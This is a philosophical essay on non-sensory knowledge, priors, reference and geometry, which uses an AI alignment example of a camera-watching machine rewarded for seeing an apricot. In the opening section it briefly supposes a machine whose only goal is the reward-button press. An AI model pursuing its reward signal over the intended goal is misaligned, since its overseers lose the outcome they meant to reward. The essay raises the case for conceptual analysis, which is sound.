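# Whether knowledge of the world can be non-sensory, and what follows for reference and for learning values

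## Four questions about the senses and the world

People and machines receive sensory input from their surroundings, such as light on a retina, pressure on the skin, pixels from a camera, or characters in a stream of text. Philosophers have disputed for centuries whether all knowledge of the world comes from such input, or whether some comes from reason or is inborn. They also dispute how words and thoughts can be about things no one has ever sensed. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face both problems when they train a system on sensory signals and want it to act on the things in the world that cause those signals.

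Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives a simple case in its article *Environmental goals*. A machine has a video camera pointed at a room where an apricot lies on a plate, and the camera delivers an image of the apricot. A human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot there.

Four separate questions arise about this machine. The first is where its concepts come from. Its builders may have written a category for apricots into the program, or it may have formed one from labelled photographs. The second is what makes it reasonable to believe that an apricot is on the plate now. The third is about reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world it is about. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a teacher who shows a machine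 real strawberries, while the machine receives a pattern of pixels from a webcam. An internal state that occurs whenever such a pattern arrives could stand for the fruit or for pictures of that sort. The fourth is what the machine's goal is about, which may be fruit on the plate, an image of fruit, or the press of the button.

The four questions are easy to confuse because in ordinary circumstances all four answers lead to the same apricot, but answering one leaves the others open. A person must learn what a vixen is before they can think that all vixens are female, but once they have the concept, they have grounds for the belief without surveying any foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* therefore distinguishes the enabling role of experience, which supplies concepts, from its evidential role, which supplies reasons. A belief is a priori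 if its justification doesn't appeal to experience, even if experience was needed to supply the concepts. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori*, Immanuel Kant used the phrase "source of knowledge" to mean the source of a belief's justification, not the source of the belief, so the phrase concerns the evidential role. Conversely, a machine built with the concept of an apricot would still have no reason to think that there is one on this plate.

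Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from what it refers to. If someone puts a wax fruit on the plate, the machine may have good grounds for believing that an apricot is there, and be wrong. For the belief to be false, it must be about apricots. A belief about the camera image alone would be true, since the image looks exactly as an apricot image should. A wild guess that there are apricots in the next room also refers to apricots, but it has no justification. A machine could also have a correct theory of the fruit, the camera and the button, with every term referring to the right thing, and still have the button press as its only goal.

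### What rationalists and empiricists claim

The quarrel between rationalism and empiricism is mainly about the origin of concepts and the justification of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), in its revision of 2021, states the usual dividing claims with a letter S for the subject area in question:

- The intuition/deduction thesis: we can know some propositions in S by intuition alone, and others by deducing them from intuited propositions.
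- The innate knowledge thesis: we have knowledge of some truths in S as part of our nature.
- The innate concept thesis: we have some of the concepts we use in S as part of our rational nature.
- The empiricism thesis: whatever knowledge we have in S comes from experience alone, and so do the concepts that we apply there.

Intuition here means direct insight. For example, one intuits that three is prime and that it is greater than two, and deduces that there is a prime greater than two. Innate knowledge is part of one's inherited make-up rather than learned. Its defenders allow that an experience may trigger it, as long as the experience does not supply the knowledge itself.

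Rationalism and empiricism are each claims about a particular subject area, S. A philosopher can consistently hold that we know arithmetic by intuition and deduction but know about fruit only by looking. Rationalists and empiricists disagree only when their claims are about the same area, and their most important disagreement is about the external world.

Historical figures don't fit neatly into the rationalist and empiricist camps. John Locke, the standard example of an empiricist, rejected innate knowledge and innate concepts, but he held that we know mathematics, morality and the existence of God by intuition and deduction. René Descartes, the standard example of a rationalist, relied heavily on sense experience in his natural philosophy. The definitions have also shifted. The 2013 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counted anyone who accepted the intuition/deduction thesis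 for some subject as a rationalist about that subject. The 2021 revision treats that thesis as shared by both camps and distinguishes rationalists by the two claims about innateness.

The camps still disagree about how much we can know by intuition. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the senses give us only instances, and that no number of instances can show that something *must* be so. Since we know that the truths of arithmetic must be so, he concluded that we know them some other way. David Hume replied by dividing all truths into relations of ideas, which we can discover by thought alone, and matters of fact, whose opposite we can always conceive. On this division, Leibniz's examples are relations of ideas, so we learn nothing from them about what exists. In *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, Bonjour (2005) calls the modern form of this view moderate empiricism,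 since it accepts a priori justification but limits it to matters of definition or meaning. Radical empiricism, which derives from W. V. Quine, rejects a priori justification altogether.

Rationalists and empiricists both have something left to explain. Light from an apricot causes our image of it, which gives at least a partial explanation of why looking is reliable. But the fact that three is prime does not seem to cause anything, including anyone's intuition of it, so rationalists need some other account of why such intuitions should be right about an external world. Empiricists must explain away the strong appearance that mathematics is about more than our own concepts.

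The plausible candidates for non-sensory knowledge are general principles, such as that images have causes or that things stay where they are when the camera turns away. No rationalist claims to know by intuition a particular matter of fact, such as whether an apricot is on the plate.

### Reasoning, inheritance, introspection and the word of others

Reasoning is the most familiar candidate for a source of knowledge other than the senses. It derives new beliefs from what a mind already has. Someone who knows that the apricot is on the plate and the plate is in the room can infer that the apricot is in the room without looking again. Another candidate is inheritance. Evolution may equip an animal with beliefs, or with dispositions to form them, and a builder may do the same for a machine. How much animals have at birth is a matter for experiment. Inheritance bypasses only the individual's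 senses, because natural selection acted on ancestors who encountered the world and survived or died as a result.

Introspection, the awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings, involves no sense organ. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" depends on it. Empiricists in the tradition of Locke still count it as experience, which they call reflection. So knowledge can be non-sensory and also empirical, and an empiricist can consistently accept non-sensory knowledge of one's own mind.

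It is better to count as experience every source that informs us about the physical world or about our own inner states, not only the five senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if experience were defined as the use of the five senses, knowledge from introspection, the sense of one's own bodily position, memory and testimony would all be a priori, as would whatever bats learn by echolocation.

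Knowledge from testimony, meaning what others say or write, is a mixed case. We receive it through the senses, by hearing or reading the words, but their sound or appearance is seldom our reason for believing them. Testimony mostly passes on someone else's justification, which may be sensory or non-sensory. A teacher who says that there is no largest prime passes on the result of a proof, while a cook who says that the apricots are ripe passes on what they learned by squeezing them. Testimony can therefore give a person or a machine information that their own senses never gathered.

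### What an image can settle

Probability theory allows a more exact statement of how much the camera contributes. Let *s* be the state of the room, which the machine cannot observe directly, and let *o* be the observation, the image. Statisticians call a quantity like *s* a latent variable: a model posits it, or infers it, to explain what the instruments record. A rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes gives the probability of the state in the light of the observation:

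P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o). Since P(o) is the same for every state, P(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) P(s).

The prior, P(s), is the probability the learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(o | s), measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the observation. The result, P(s | o), is the posterior.

Now suppose that only two states are possible. Either there is a real apricot on the plate, or someone has put a screen showing an apricot in front of the camera. The image has a probability of 0.9 in either state, and the machine starts out 99 per cent confident that the apricot is real.

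| State | Prior | Likelihood of the image | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real apricot | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.99 |
| Screen showing an apricot | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The products sum to 0.900, and dividing each by that sum returns the machine's prior probabilities. This happens because the posterior odds between two states equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. When the likelihoods are equal, that ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 after one image or a million. A machine that started at 50 to 50 would stay there too. Observation cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same observations, so if the machine gives one of them a higher probability, the difference comes from its prior.

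This result is narrower than it may look. Suppose a second camera views the plate from the side, and the probability that it shows a round fruit is 0.9 given a real apricot and 0.09 given a flat screen. If it does show a round fruit, the odds in favor of a real apricot rise from 99 to 1 to 990 to 1. Most rival hypotheses in ordinary life differ somewhere in what they predict, and a learner that can move around or add instruments can often find where. But the hypothesis that there is a screen in front of each camera would again predict everything the two cameras record. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Adding more cameras doesn't remove the problem, because for any set of cameras one can describe a new arrangement of screens that would produce the same images.

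A prior also need not be a priori knowledge, because it can be the posterior from earlier observations. The figure of 0.99 may reflect how rare screens have been in this kitchen. But the machine learned that they are rare through its cameras, and it needed an earlier prior to interpret those images. The first prior in this chain did not come from the learner's own observations.

### Hume's problem, and what neutrality costs

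In 1739 Hume raised a related problem that does not involve probabilities. His problem of induction concerns inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as inferring that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because all the bread so far has been. He argued that these inferences rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. A demonstrative argument cannot support this principle, because there is no contradiction in the idea that the course of nature will change. An argument from experience cannot support it either, because the principle's past success justifies its future use only if the future will resemble the past, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds that Hume did not advise anyone to stop making these inferences. He thought that custom, "a species of natural instincts",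 leads people to expect heat when they see flame.

His case differs from the apricot in that one can eat the loaf tomorrow and find out, whereas no later image through the same camera will expose a perfect screen. Still, in both cases something besides the data has to favour one continuation, or one hidden cause, over its rivals.

The no-free-lunch theorems, developed in the 1990s mainly by David Wolpert, extend the point to every learning rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a breakfast of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oats will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning rule must give a prediction for each of seven possible records (the blank one, two records of one day, four of two days), so there are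 2⁷ = 128 rules. The rule "always predict T" makes no mistakes in the history TTT, three in NNN, one in each of three other histories, and two in each of the remaining three. All 128 rules have this same tally, spread differently over the histories. Averaged over all eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time, including the perverse rules that predict a change after every run of identical outcomes.

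Critics object to the averaging because weighting all histories equally treats each breakfast as the toss of a fair coin. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so it is no surprise that all rules do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the criticism but keep a weaker conclusion that needs no averaging: for any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well.

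In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two priors that both seem to assume nothing lead to different predictions. An urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If every *proportion* of white has the same prior probability, then after *n* white balls in *N* draws, the probability that the next is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). Ninety whites in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89. But if every *sequence* of colours has the same prior probability, the answer is one half whatever has come before, so a learner with this prior never picks up the pattern. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) holds that useful statistical inference requires a non-uniform choice, and that the theory gives no guidance on which to make.

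In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed avoiding a special choice by mixing the predictions of all possible computer programs. If each program has a positive weight *w*, the mixture's total loss, on a standard logarithmic measure, exceeds that of any single program by at most −log *w* on any data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why this falls short of a universal prior. Betting on computable patterns already assumes something about nature. No computer can run the mixture either, for a reason that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which each outcome is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore never learns to predict the sequence, though another program would predict it perfectly. Solomonoff's other proposals relax the requirement that a computer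 be able to run the predictor, but Sterkenburg argues that a generalised version of Putnam's argument defeats them too.

### Knowledge or a lucky assumption

If the machine is right about the apricot, that is partly because of a prior it could not have learned from its images. The dispute is over whether that prior counts as knowledge. Knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can also be true. Philosophers call this further requirement warrant.

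One widespread answer is that a first prior has no warrant of its own. On what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view", rationality requires that a person's probabilities cohere and that new data change them by the rule, but it does not constrain the starting point. The machine's conclusion is then justified only relative to its prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a similar position for learning algorithms, which they treat as taking two inputs, data and a model that encodes the user's assumptions. Following Elliott Sober, they also note that Hume may have asked for too much. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction needs the same one, the uniformity of nature. We can at least check a claim about how often people put screens in front of kitchen cameras. The check will rest on further assumptions, so the regress remains, but it looks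 more like ordinary inquiry than like accepting something on faith.

The opposing answer comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief has warrant if the process behind it generally produces true beliefs. Peter Carruthers uses it to defend innate knowledge. He argues that natural selection tends to produce true beliefs of certain kinds, so those beliefs count as knowledge even though the people who hold them never had evidence for them. The same argument would apply to a well-made prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection. On this account, an innate belief and a belief formed by seeing something have warrant for the same reason, and an experience triggers both, so it is hard to say what is distinctively innate about the first. This weakens the rationalist's classification of the belief as innate more than it weakens the claim that the belief is knowledge.

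Others look for a prior that would be reasonable for anyone. Some philosophers hold that certain propositions are reasonable by default, without any evidence. A popular candidate in machine learning is a preference for simple hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) maintains that this preference, together with a general bias towards structured environments, allows a proof that induction works. "Apricot" does seem simpler than "screen, plus a recording of an apricot". But the proof assumes the bias towards structure, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to write the hypotheses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the simplicity bias of modern machine learning as a special and substantive assumption about which models are good, which seems the more accurate description.

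Two machines might have the same prior of 0.99, one because its engineers counted screens in a thousand kitchens and the other because its engineers typed in a number at random. Faced with the same plate, both machines reach the same posterior and do the same thing. A reliabilist will say that only the first machine knows that the apricot is real. Someone who thinks a knower must itself have access to the reasons will say that neither does.

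## What a mind without senses could think and know

The Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna, d. 1037) asked his readers to imagine coming into existence all at once, fully grown, in mid-air. They see nothing, they cannot feel the air on their skin, and their limbs are too far apart to touch. He thought a person in this state would have no doubt that they existed, but would not affirm the existence of their hands, heart or brain, or of anything outside them. Philosophers call this thought experiment the floating man or flying man.

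Avicenna used the floating man to argue that the soul is distinct from the body. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, read him as claiming only that a relation to a body is not part of the essence of a soul, just as having three equal sides is not part of the essence of a triangle. Many critics think even this doesn't follow. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, illustrates their objection with someone who concludes that Peter Parker is not Spiderman because they are aware of one and not the other. The floating man might likewise be aware of his body without realising that it is his. Almotahari, in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, replies that Avicenna's argument is about knowing a thing, not about knowing that something is so. If Lady Gaga is widely known and Jane Bloggs isn't, they are two different people. Almotahari thinks that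 "I know myself directly, but I do not know my body directly" appears to support the conclusion that I am not my body in the same way.

For knowledge without the senses, the important premise is that the man is aware of himself. The medieval philosopher Matthew of Aquasparta concluded from the case only that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge, which could be true even if the self is a body. But Avicenna gives no argument for the premise when he presents the case, and expects a perceptive reader to find it obvious. The floating man also still has his senses. He would see if nothing blocked his sight, and he may feel his heartbeat or picture a hand.

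### Chalmers's pure thinker

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2023) describes a stricter case, a "pure thinker" that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no imagery. He uses it to argue against the sense-thought thesis, which holds that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. "Or earlier" allows for people who lose their senses and go on thinking.

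Chalmers defines sensing broadly, to include any input from the outside world, sensory experience, or picture-like representation. He also includes awareness of the body's position and condition, but not introspection. This broad definition favors his opponents, because it makes it easier for every thinker to count as having sensed something.

The thesis may well be true of human beings. Helen Keller, the deafblind writer sometimes cited as a counterexample, had touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. He argues against the claim that all possible minds need senses to think. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas also rejected that claim, since they tied human thought to the senses but believed that God or angels think without them.

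His argument runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, at least on first reflection. For example, a computer system with no inputs might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. Whatever we can conceive of on first reflection is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a further consideration that undermines either the conceiving or the step to possibility.
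3. There is no good candidate for a defeater.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Thinking might turn out to have a hidden essence that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H₂O. A chemist in 1700 could have conceived of water without hydrogen, even though such a thing is impossible. Suppose all human thinking depends on some state T, which requires a capacity to sense. Then a system that proved theorems without T might be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so tied to human beings. Even if it is, he adds, a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks.

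### Theories that would rule it out

Several theories of the mind could explain why thought would depend on the senses. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all of them. Chalmers accepts or finds plausible most of the weak versions, but he argues that only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker and that they have much less support.

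Concept empiricism concerns what the mind makes its concepts from. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) proposes that attention selects part of a perceptual state, which the brain stores permanently and later uses as a symbol. Jesse Prinz holds that "all (human) concepts are copies or combinations of copies of perceptual representations" (quoted from his book in *Empiricism regained (comments on Prinz's Furnishing the Mind)*, 2003). He is willing to accept that some concepts are innate. An innate concept could still consist of perceptual material, so his view is more about the format of concepts than their origin.

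Psychologists call a representation modal if it keeps the character of a particular sense, as a visual image does, and amodal if it is an abstract description that belongs to no sense. Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Modal and amodal cognition*, report that most accounts of human concepts now combine the two. A concept of a dog might contain a list of typical attributes along with traces of dogs the person has seen, heard and smelled. If that is right, strong concept empiricism is false even of people. Facts about human brains alone also could not establish strong concept empiricism for every possible mind, and Chalmers points out that Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

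Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that thinking about water requires some connection with water. Tyler Burge argued that people can possess even a concept such as *two* by relying on others in their linguistic community to fix what a word means. But it doesn't follow that everyone who has the concept must have it in that way.

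Chalmers helped develop the extended mind thesis, on which tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. He and Andy Clark argued that an external process that plays the same role as an internal one deserves the same status. That comparison assumes that some thinking happens without external tools. Defenders of embodied and enactive theories hold that thought partly consists of bodily processes or movement. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may require mental action, such as carrying out a step in a proof, but finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires the capacity to move a body.

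### The best case against it

Opponents have two good replies. The first is that conceiving of something is weak evidence that it is possible when we know little about its nature. We can easily imagine a mathematician proving Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and just as easily imagine one finding a counterexample. Yet the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so one of these scenes is impossible in a way we fail to notice. We may be making the same mistake when we imagine a computer making judgements without senses. We picture a machine that rearranges symbols, and we add the judging ourselves. Chalmers's rule treats the scene as possible until someone finds an obstacle, but our failure to find one means little while we have no settled theory of thinking.

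The other reply is that the symbols in such a machine would mean nothing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them only if sensing and acting connect them to the world. When the machine prints "1 + 1 = 2", perhaps only its readers are thinking about numbers. Experiments suggest that people use spatial and perceptual systems when they think about numbers, so even our arithmetic may be partly sensory. But those systems could help people do arithmetic without being part of arithmetical thought itself.

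The charge of meaninglessness is weakest for arithmetic. *Knowledge from experience* (Ordóñez Angulo, 2021) discusses Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who has perfect senses and memory but cannot generalise. Funes gives each number its own name and calls 7,013 "Máximo Pérez". On a popular view of mathematics, 7,013 is a place in a structure, defined by its relations to the other numbers. Since Funes doesn't grasp those relations, Ordóñez Angulo concludes that "Máximo Pérez" refers to nothing. If this view is right, more sensory detail would not have helped Funes, but a pure thinker that could relate the numbers correctly could think about 7,013.

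Someone might accept this and still doubt that the floating man can think about himself. Almotahari develops an objection from the work of Gareth Evans, a philosopher who emphasised the body's role in self-knowledge. To think "I", a mind must understand the difference between "I think" and "it thinks", and that may require it to represent a space in which it could move and act. Even a direct sense of "up" and "down" comes from how an agent would move, since "up" is not just where one's head is. If this is right, a mind that never had a body could not think of itself as itself. Almotahari offers the objection tentatively. Even if it succeeds, it does not rescue the sense-thought thesis, because it threatens self-knowledge but not arithmetic.

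Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between Harnad's and Chalmers's. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argue that an agent without a body could have all four if it were grounded, for example in a digital environment. A pure thinker would be a poor candidate for intelligence by this standard because it has no environment to learn from, but this leaves open whether it could think that two and two make four.

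### What it could think

Chalmers argues that if a pure thinker is possible, it could think about more than numbers and itself. It could use concepts from logic (*and*, *exists*), metaphysics (*object*, *part*) and semantics (*truth*), as well as the concepts of cause, law and chance. These concepts are enough for thoughts about an outside world. The thinker could think that there is a thinker other than itself (∃x (x thinks and x ≠ me)). It could also suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities *q*, *r* and *s* related by a certain mathematical law.

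Those thoughts describe the world's structure but little of what fills it. Chalmers lists several kinds of concept that a pure thinker could not fully possess, though it would often have a substitute.

| Concept | What a pure thinker would lack | The nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Red, loud, painful | The experience | An account of how such qualities relate to one another |
| "That thing", said of something in view | Anything in view | "The thing causing this thought" |
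| Barack Obama, or water | A causal connection with the man or the liquid | A description that happens to fit |
| Walking, singing | The experience of moving a body | A theory of such movements |
| Space | The way space looks and feels | Space as mathematics describes it |

Time is harder to classify. In his lecture slides, *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) includes *now* and *before* among the concepts a pure thinker could have. In the published text, he suggests more cautiously that a pure thinker might acquire the concept of time by noticing that its thoughts come one after another. The lecture was mainly about language models, which receive text and so are not strictly pure thinkers by his definition.

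The historian of philosophy Catherine Wilson thinks a mind without senses would be "numb and inert", with at most imageless thought and intellectual memory. She was writing about the immortal souls Descartes believed in. Chalmers agrees such a life would not be much fun, but he denies that a mind able to do mathematics and form theories about the world would be almost nothing.

### From having a thought to having a reason

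Entertaining the idea that something causes one's thoughts does not give one a reason to believe it. A pure thinker could, however, have good reasons to believe mathematical claims. For example, multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. That number must therefore have a prime factor that is not on the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. This proof does not rely on observation.

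A pure thinker without introspection could state a hypothesis about what the world happens to contain, such as that other minds exist, but it would have great difficulty supporting it. It might even lack a reason to accept "I think", since our reason for accepting that seems to be our awareness of our own thoughts.

A mind without senses could get data from introspection. Suppose it notices that after every thousand thoughts it finds itself in the middle of a proof with some steps missing. It could infer the best explanation, which philosophers call abduction, and conclude that something interrupts it at regular intervals. It could then predict when the next gap will come and check. Chalmers says that such a being might develop a small empirical science of its own thought. But if a faulty power supply and a second mind would produce the same pattern of gaps, it could not tell from the pattern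 which was the cause, just as one could not tell an apricot from a screen using a single image, and it would have no other source of data to check against.

Since introspection counts as experience, an empiricist could accept all of that science as knowledge. The harder question for empiricists is whether reason can discover facts about the outside world without any experience as evidence.

### Geometry as the test case

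For more than two thousand years, geometry was the most convincing example of knowledge of the world that doesn't come from the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that we know by intuition and deduction that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, and that this is a truth about a reality independent of our thought. The usual proof starts with a line through the top corner of the triangle, parallel to the base. The angles between this line and the triangle's two sides equal the two angles at the base, and together with the angle at the top they make a straight line, or 180 degrees.

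Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), agreed that we know this a priori but denied that it follows from the definition of a triangle. Someone who only analyses the concept of a figure with three straight sides will never reach the result. They have to construct a triangle, on paper or in imagination, and see what must be true of it. Kant therefore called geometry a priori but also synthetic, which means that its truths go beyond what their concepts contain.

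This raises the problem of why we should be able to learn anything about the objects around us from a construction in the imagination. Kant answered that space is the form in which human beings perceive outer things. Any outer thing we can perceive must then obey the geometry of that form, and we can know this in advance. It follows that geometry describes things as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. This explanation would not apply to a pure thinker, which perceives no outer things and so has no form in which to perceive them.

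The proof depends on an assumption about parallels. In its modern form, the assumption states that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary independently published geometries in which there are many such parallels. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place. For a triangle of area *A* on a surface with constant curvature *K*, the sum of the angles in radians is

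α + β + γ = π + KA.

In Euclid's geometry, *K* is zero and a triangle's angles always sum to π, or 180 degrees. In Lobachevsky's, *K* is negative, so the sum is smaller. On a sphere of radius *R*, *K* equals 1/R². A triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way along it and back up to the pole covers an eighth of the sphere. Its area is πR²/2, so its angles sum to 3π/2, or 270 degrees. In a small enough triangle, *KA* is too small for a surveyor to detect, which helps explain why Euclid's geometry seemed obvious.

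In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to model Lobachevsky's geometry within Euclid's, and later work made clear that if Euclid's geometry contains no contradiction, neither does Lobachevsky's. This raised the question of which geometry describes physical space. It does not refute Kant, who never claimed that denying Euclid's geometry was contradictory.

Albert Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and it gave an answer that astronomers could test. According to the theory, mass curves space and time, and starlight that grazes the Sun should bend by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A Newtonian calculation, which treats light as a stream of falling particles, gives half as much, about 0.87. Einstein had obtained nearly the same figure in 1911, before he included the curvature of space. Measuring how much starlight bends therefore provides evidence about whether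 space is curved.

During the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed the stars near the Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. The best plates from Sobral showed starlight deflected by 1.98 arcseconds, and those from Príncipe, where clouds interfered, showed 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. Historians have argued over that decision, but the case for general relativity's prediction no longer depends on it, because later measurements with radio telescopes agree with the theory to better than one part in a thousand.

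### Geometry and physics tested together

The eclipse photographs recorded the positions of stars. To infer the shape of space from them, a physicist needs assumptions about how light travels and how telescopes work. Henri Poincaré had argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that such assumptions are unavoidable. If the angles of a huge triangle of light rays did not sum to 180 degrees, one could either give up Euclid's geometry or keep it and say that light does not travel in straight lines.

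Poincaré imagined a world inside a sphere of radius *R*, where the temperature falls from the centre to the edge. All objects shrink equally and instantly as they cool, so their length at a distance *r* from the centre is proportional to R² − r². A rod one metre long at the centre would be 75 centimetres long halfway to the edge, and 19 centimetres long nine tenths of the way there. The inhabitants and their steps shrink too, so they never reach the edge and believe their world is infinite. Light also bends in a way that matches the shrinking. When the inhabitants survey their world, they find Lobachevsky's geometry. An outsider could say their space is Euclidean and temperature distorts their rulers, but no measurement inside the sphere could settle which of them is right.

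Poincaré concluded that the axioms of geometry are conventions chosen for convenience. He expected scientists always to keep Euclid's because they are the simplest. Replying in his lecture "Geometry and Experience" (1921), Einstein accepted that, in principle, experience tests only the combination of geometry and physics. But he argued that if we take ordinary solid bodies to be nearly rigid and use them to define length, geometry becomes a branch of physics that measurement can confirm or refute. He said that mathematical propositions are certain only insofar as they do not refer to reality.

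Poincaré was right that we could keep Euclid's geometry whatever we observed, but wrong that scientists would choose to. One can still describe gravity with a flat background and a field that distorts every ruler and clock, but no instrument would reveal the background, and most physicists find the theory simpler overall with curved geometry. Neither view of geometry supports the rationalist. If geometry is a claim about how rulers and light behave, experience can show that Euclid was wrong. If we can protect Euclid from any result by changing the physics, his geometry implies nothing about rulers and light until we add the physics. A mind without senses could prove theorems in both Euclid's geometry and Lobachevsky's, but it could not work out which of them applied to the physical world.

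### Principles that are a priori for a time

Hans Reichenbach tried to save part of Kant's view in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920). He thought Kant had used "a priori" for two different properties of principles: being certain for all time, and helping to constitute the object of knowledge by connecting mathematical terms with things we can observe. Relativity showed that no principle of physics is certain for all time, but Reichenbach thought every theory still needs principles that make this connection. He soon moved closer to Poincaré and called such principles definitions.

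Michael Friedman revived the earlier idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). Newton's law of gravitation describes how bodies accelerate, but "acceleration" has no definite meaning until the laws of motion and Euclid's geometry specify what counts as unaccelerated movement. General relativity likewise depends on Riemann's mathematics and the principle that freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. Without them, no observation could count for or against Einstein's equations. Friedman calls such principles a priori relative to a theory, and they can change when the theory does.

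On this account, Euclid's geometry once seemed immune to evidence because it helped give the evidence its meaning. But the account changes the meaning of "a priori". Friedman's principles count as a priori because they make it possible to test a theory, even if no one has grounds for them independent of experience. Physicists gave up the old principles partly because of what they observed.

### Quine's challenge and a rationalist answer

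W. V. Quine would say that geometry is only a conspicuous example of how all our beliefs work. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a connected web. When a prediction fails, we can save any belief by changing others, and we may give up any belief if doing so improves the whole. This includes the laws of logic. He noted that some people had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or false. We are more reluctant to revise arithmetic than our beliefs about the weather, but on Quine's view this is a difference of degree.

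Friedman objects that Quine's web of belief makes all beliefs alike, whereas some must be in place before others can be tested. A Newtonian could have given up the law of gravitation and kept the laws of motion, but the law of gravitation would make no sense without some laws of motion. Quine could accept this and still say that the evidence for the whole web comes from experience.

Laurence BonJour's *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) gives a more fundamental answer. When people draw a conclusion that goes beyond what they observe, they rely on the claim that their observations entail it or make it likely. If they have only observations to support that claim, they need another inference to get from those observations to the claim, and the same problem arises. BonJour concludes that someone who rejects all a priori justification must give up reasoning altogether, which he calls intellectual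 suicide. He makes a similar point about Quine's web of belief. Quine tells us to prefer the simplest overall set of beliefs that fits experience, but we need some reason to think that simpler sets are more likely to be true, and some way of telling when a set fails to fit.

On BonJour's view, a priori beliefs can be mistaken. A mathematician who finds an error in a proof gives up a belief that seemed evident, and may do so by thinking alone. BonJour can therefore admit that people were wrong about Euclidean geometry without giving up reason as a source of justification. Quine replied that we have no position outside science from which to justify its methods, and can only improve them from within, like sailors who must repair their ship at sea.

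BonJour seems right that no one can reason without relying on some principles that observation does not supply. But a sceptic could agree and conclude that reasoning is unjustified, so our need for these principles does not show that we know them to be true. The principles concern what follows from evidence and how strongly it supports a conclusion. Even if we do know them, they would enable a pure thinker to draw conclusions from the gaps in its own thoughts, but not to work out whether the space outside is curved.

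## What newborn animals know before they have seen anything

Domestic chicks are precocial, meaning they can walk, see and feed themselves soon after hatching. Unlike Chalmers's pure thinker, a chick has senses, but an experimenter can hatch it in darkness, control everything it sees from then on, and test it within days. If the chick then acts on information about objects or animals that nothing in its cage could have supplied, that information must have come from somewhere other than its eyes.

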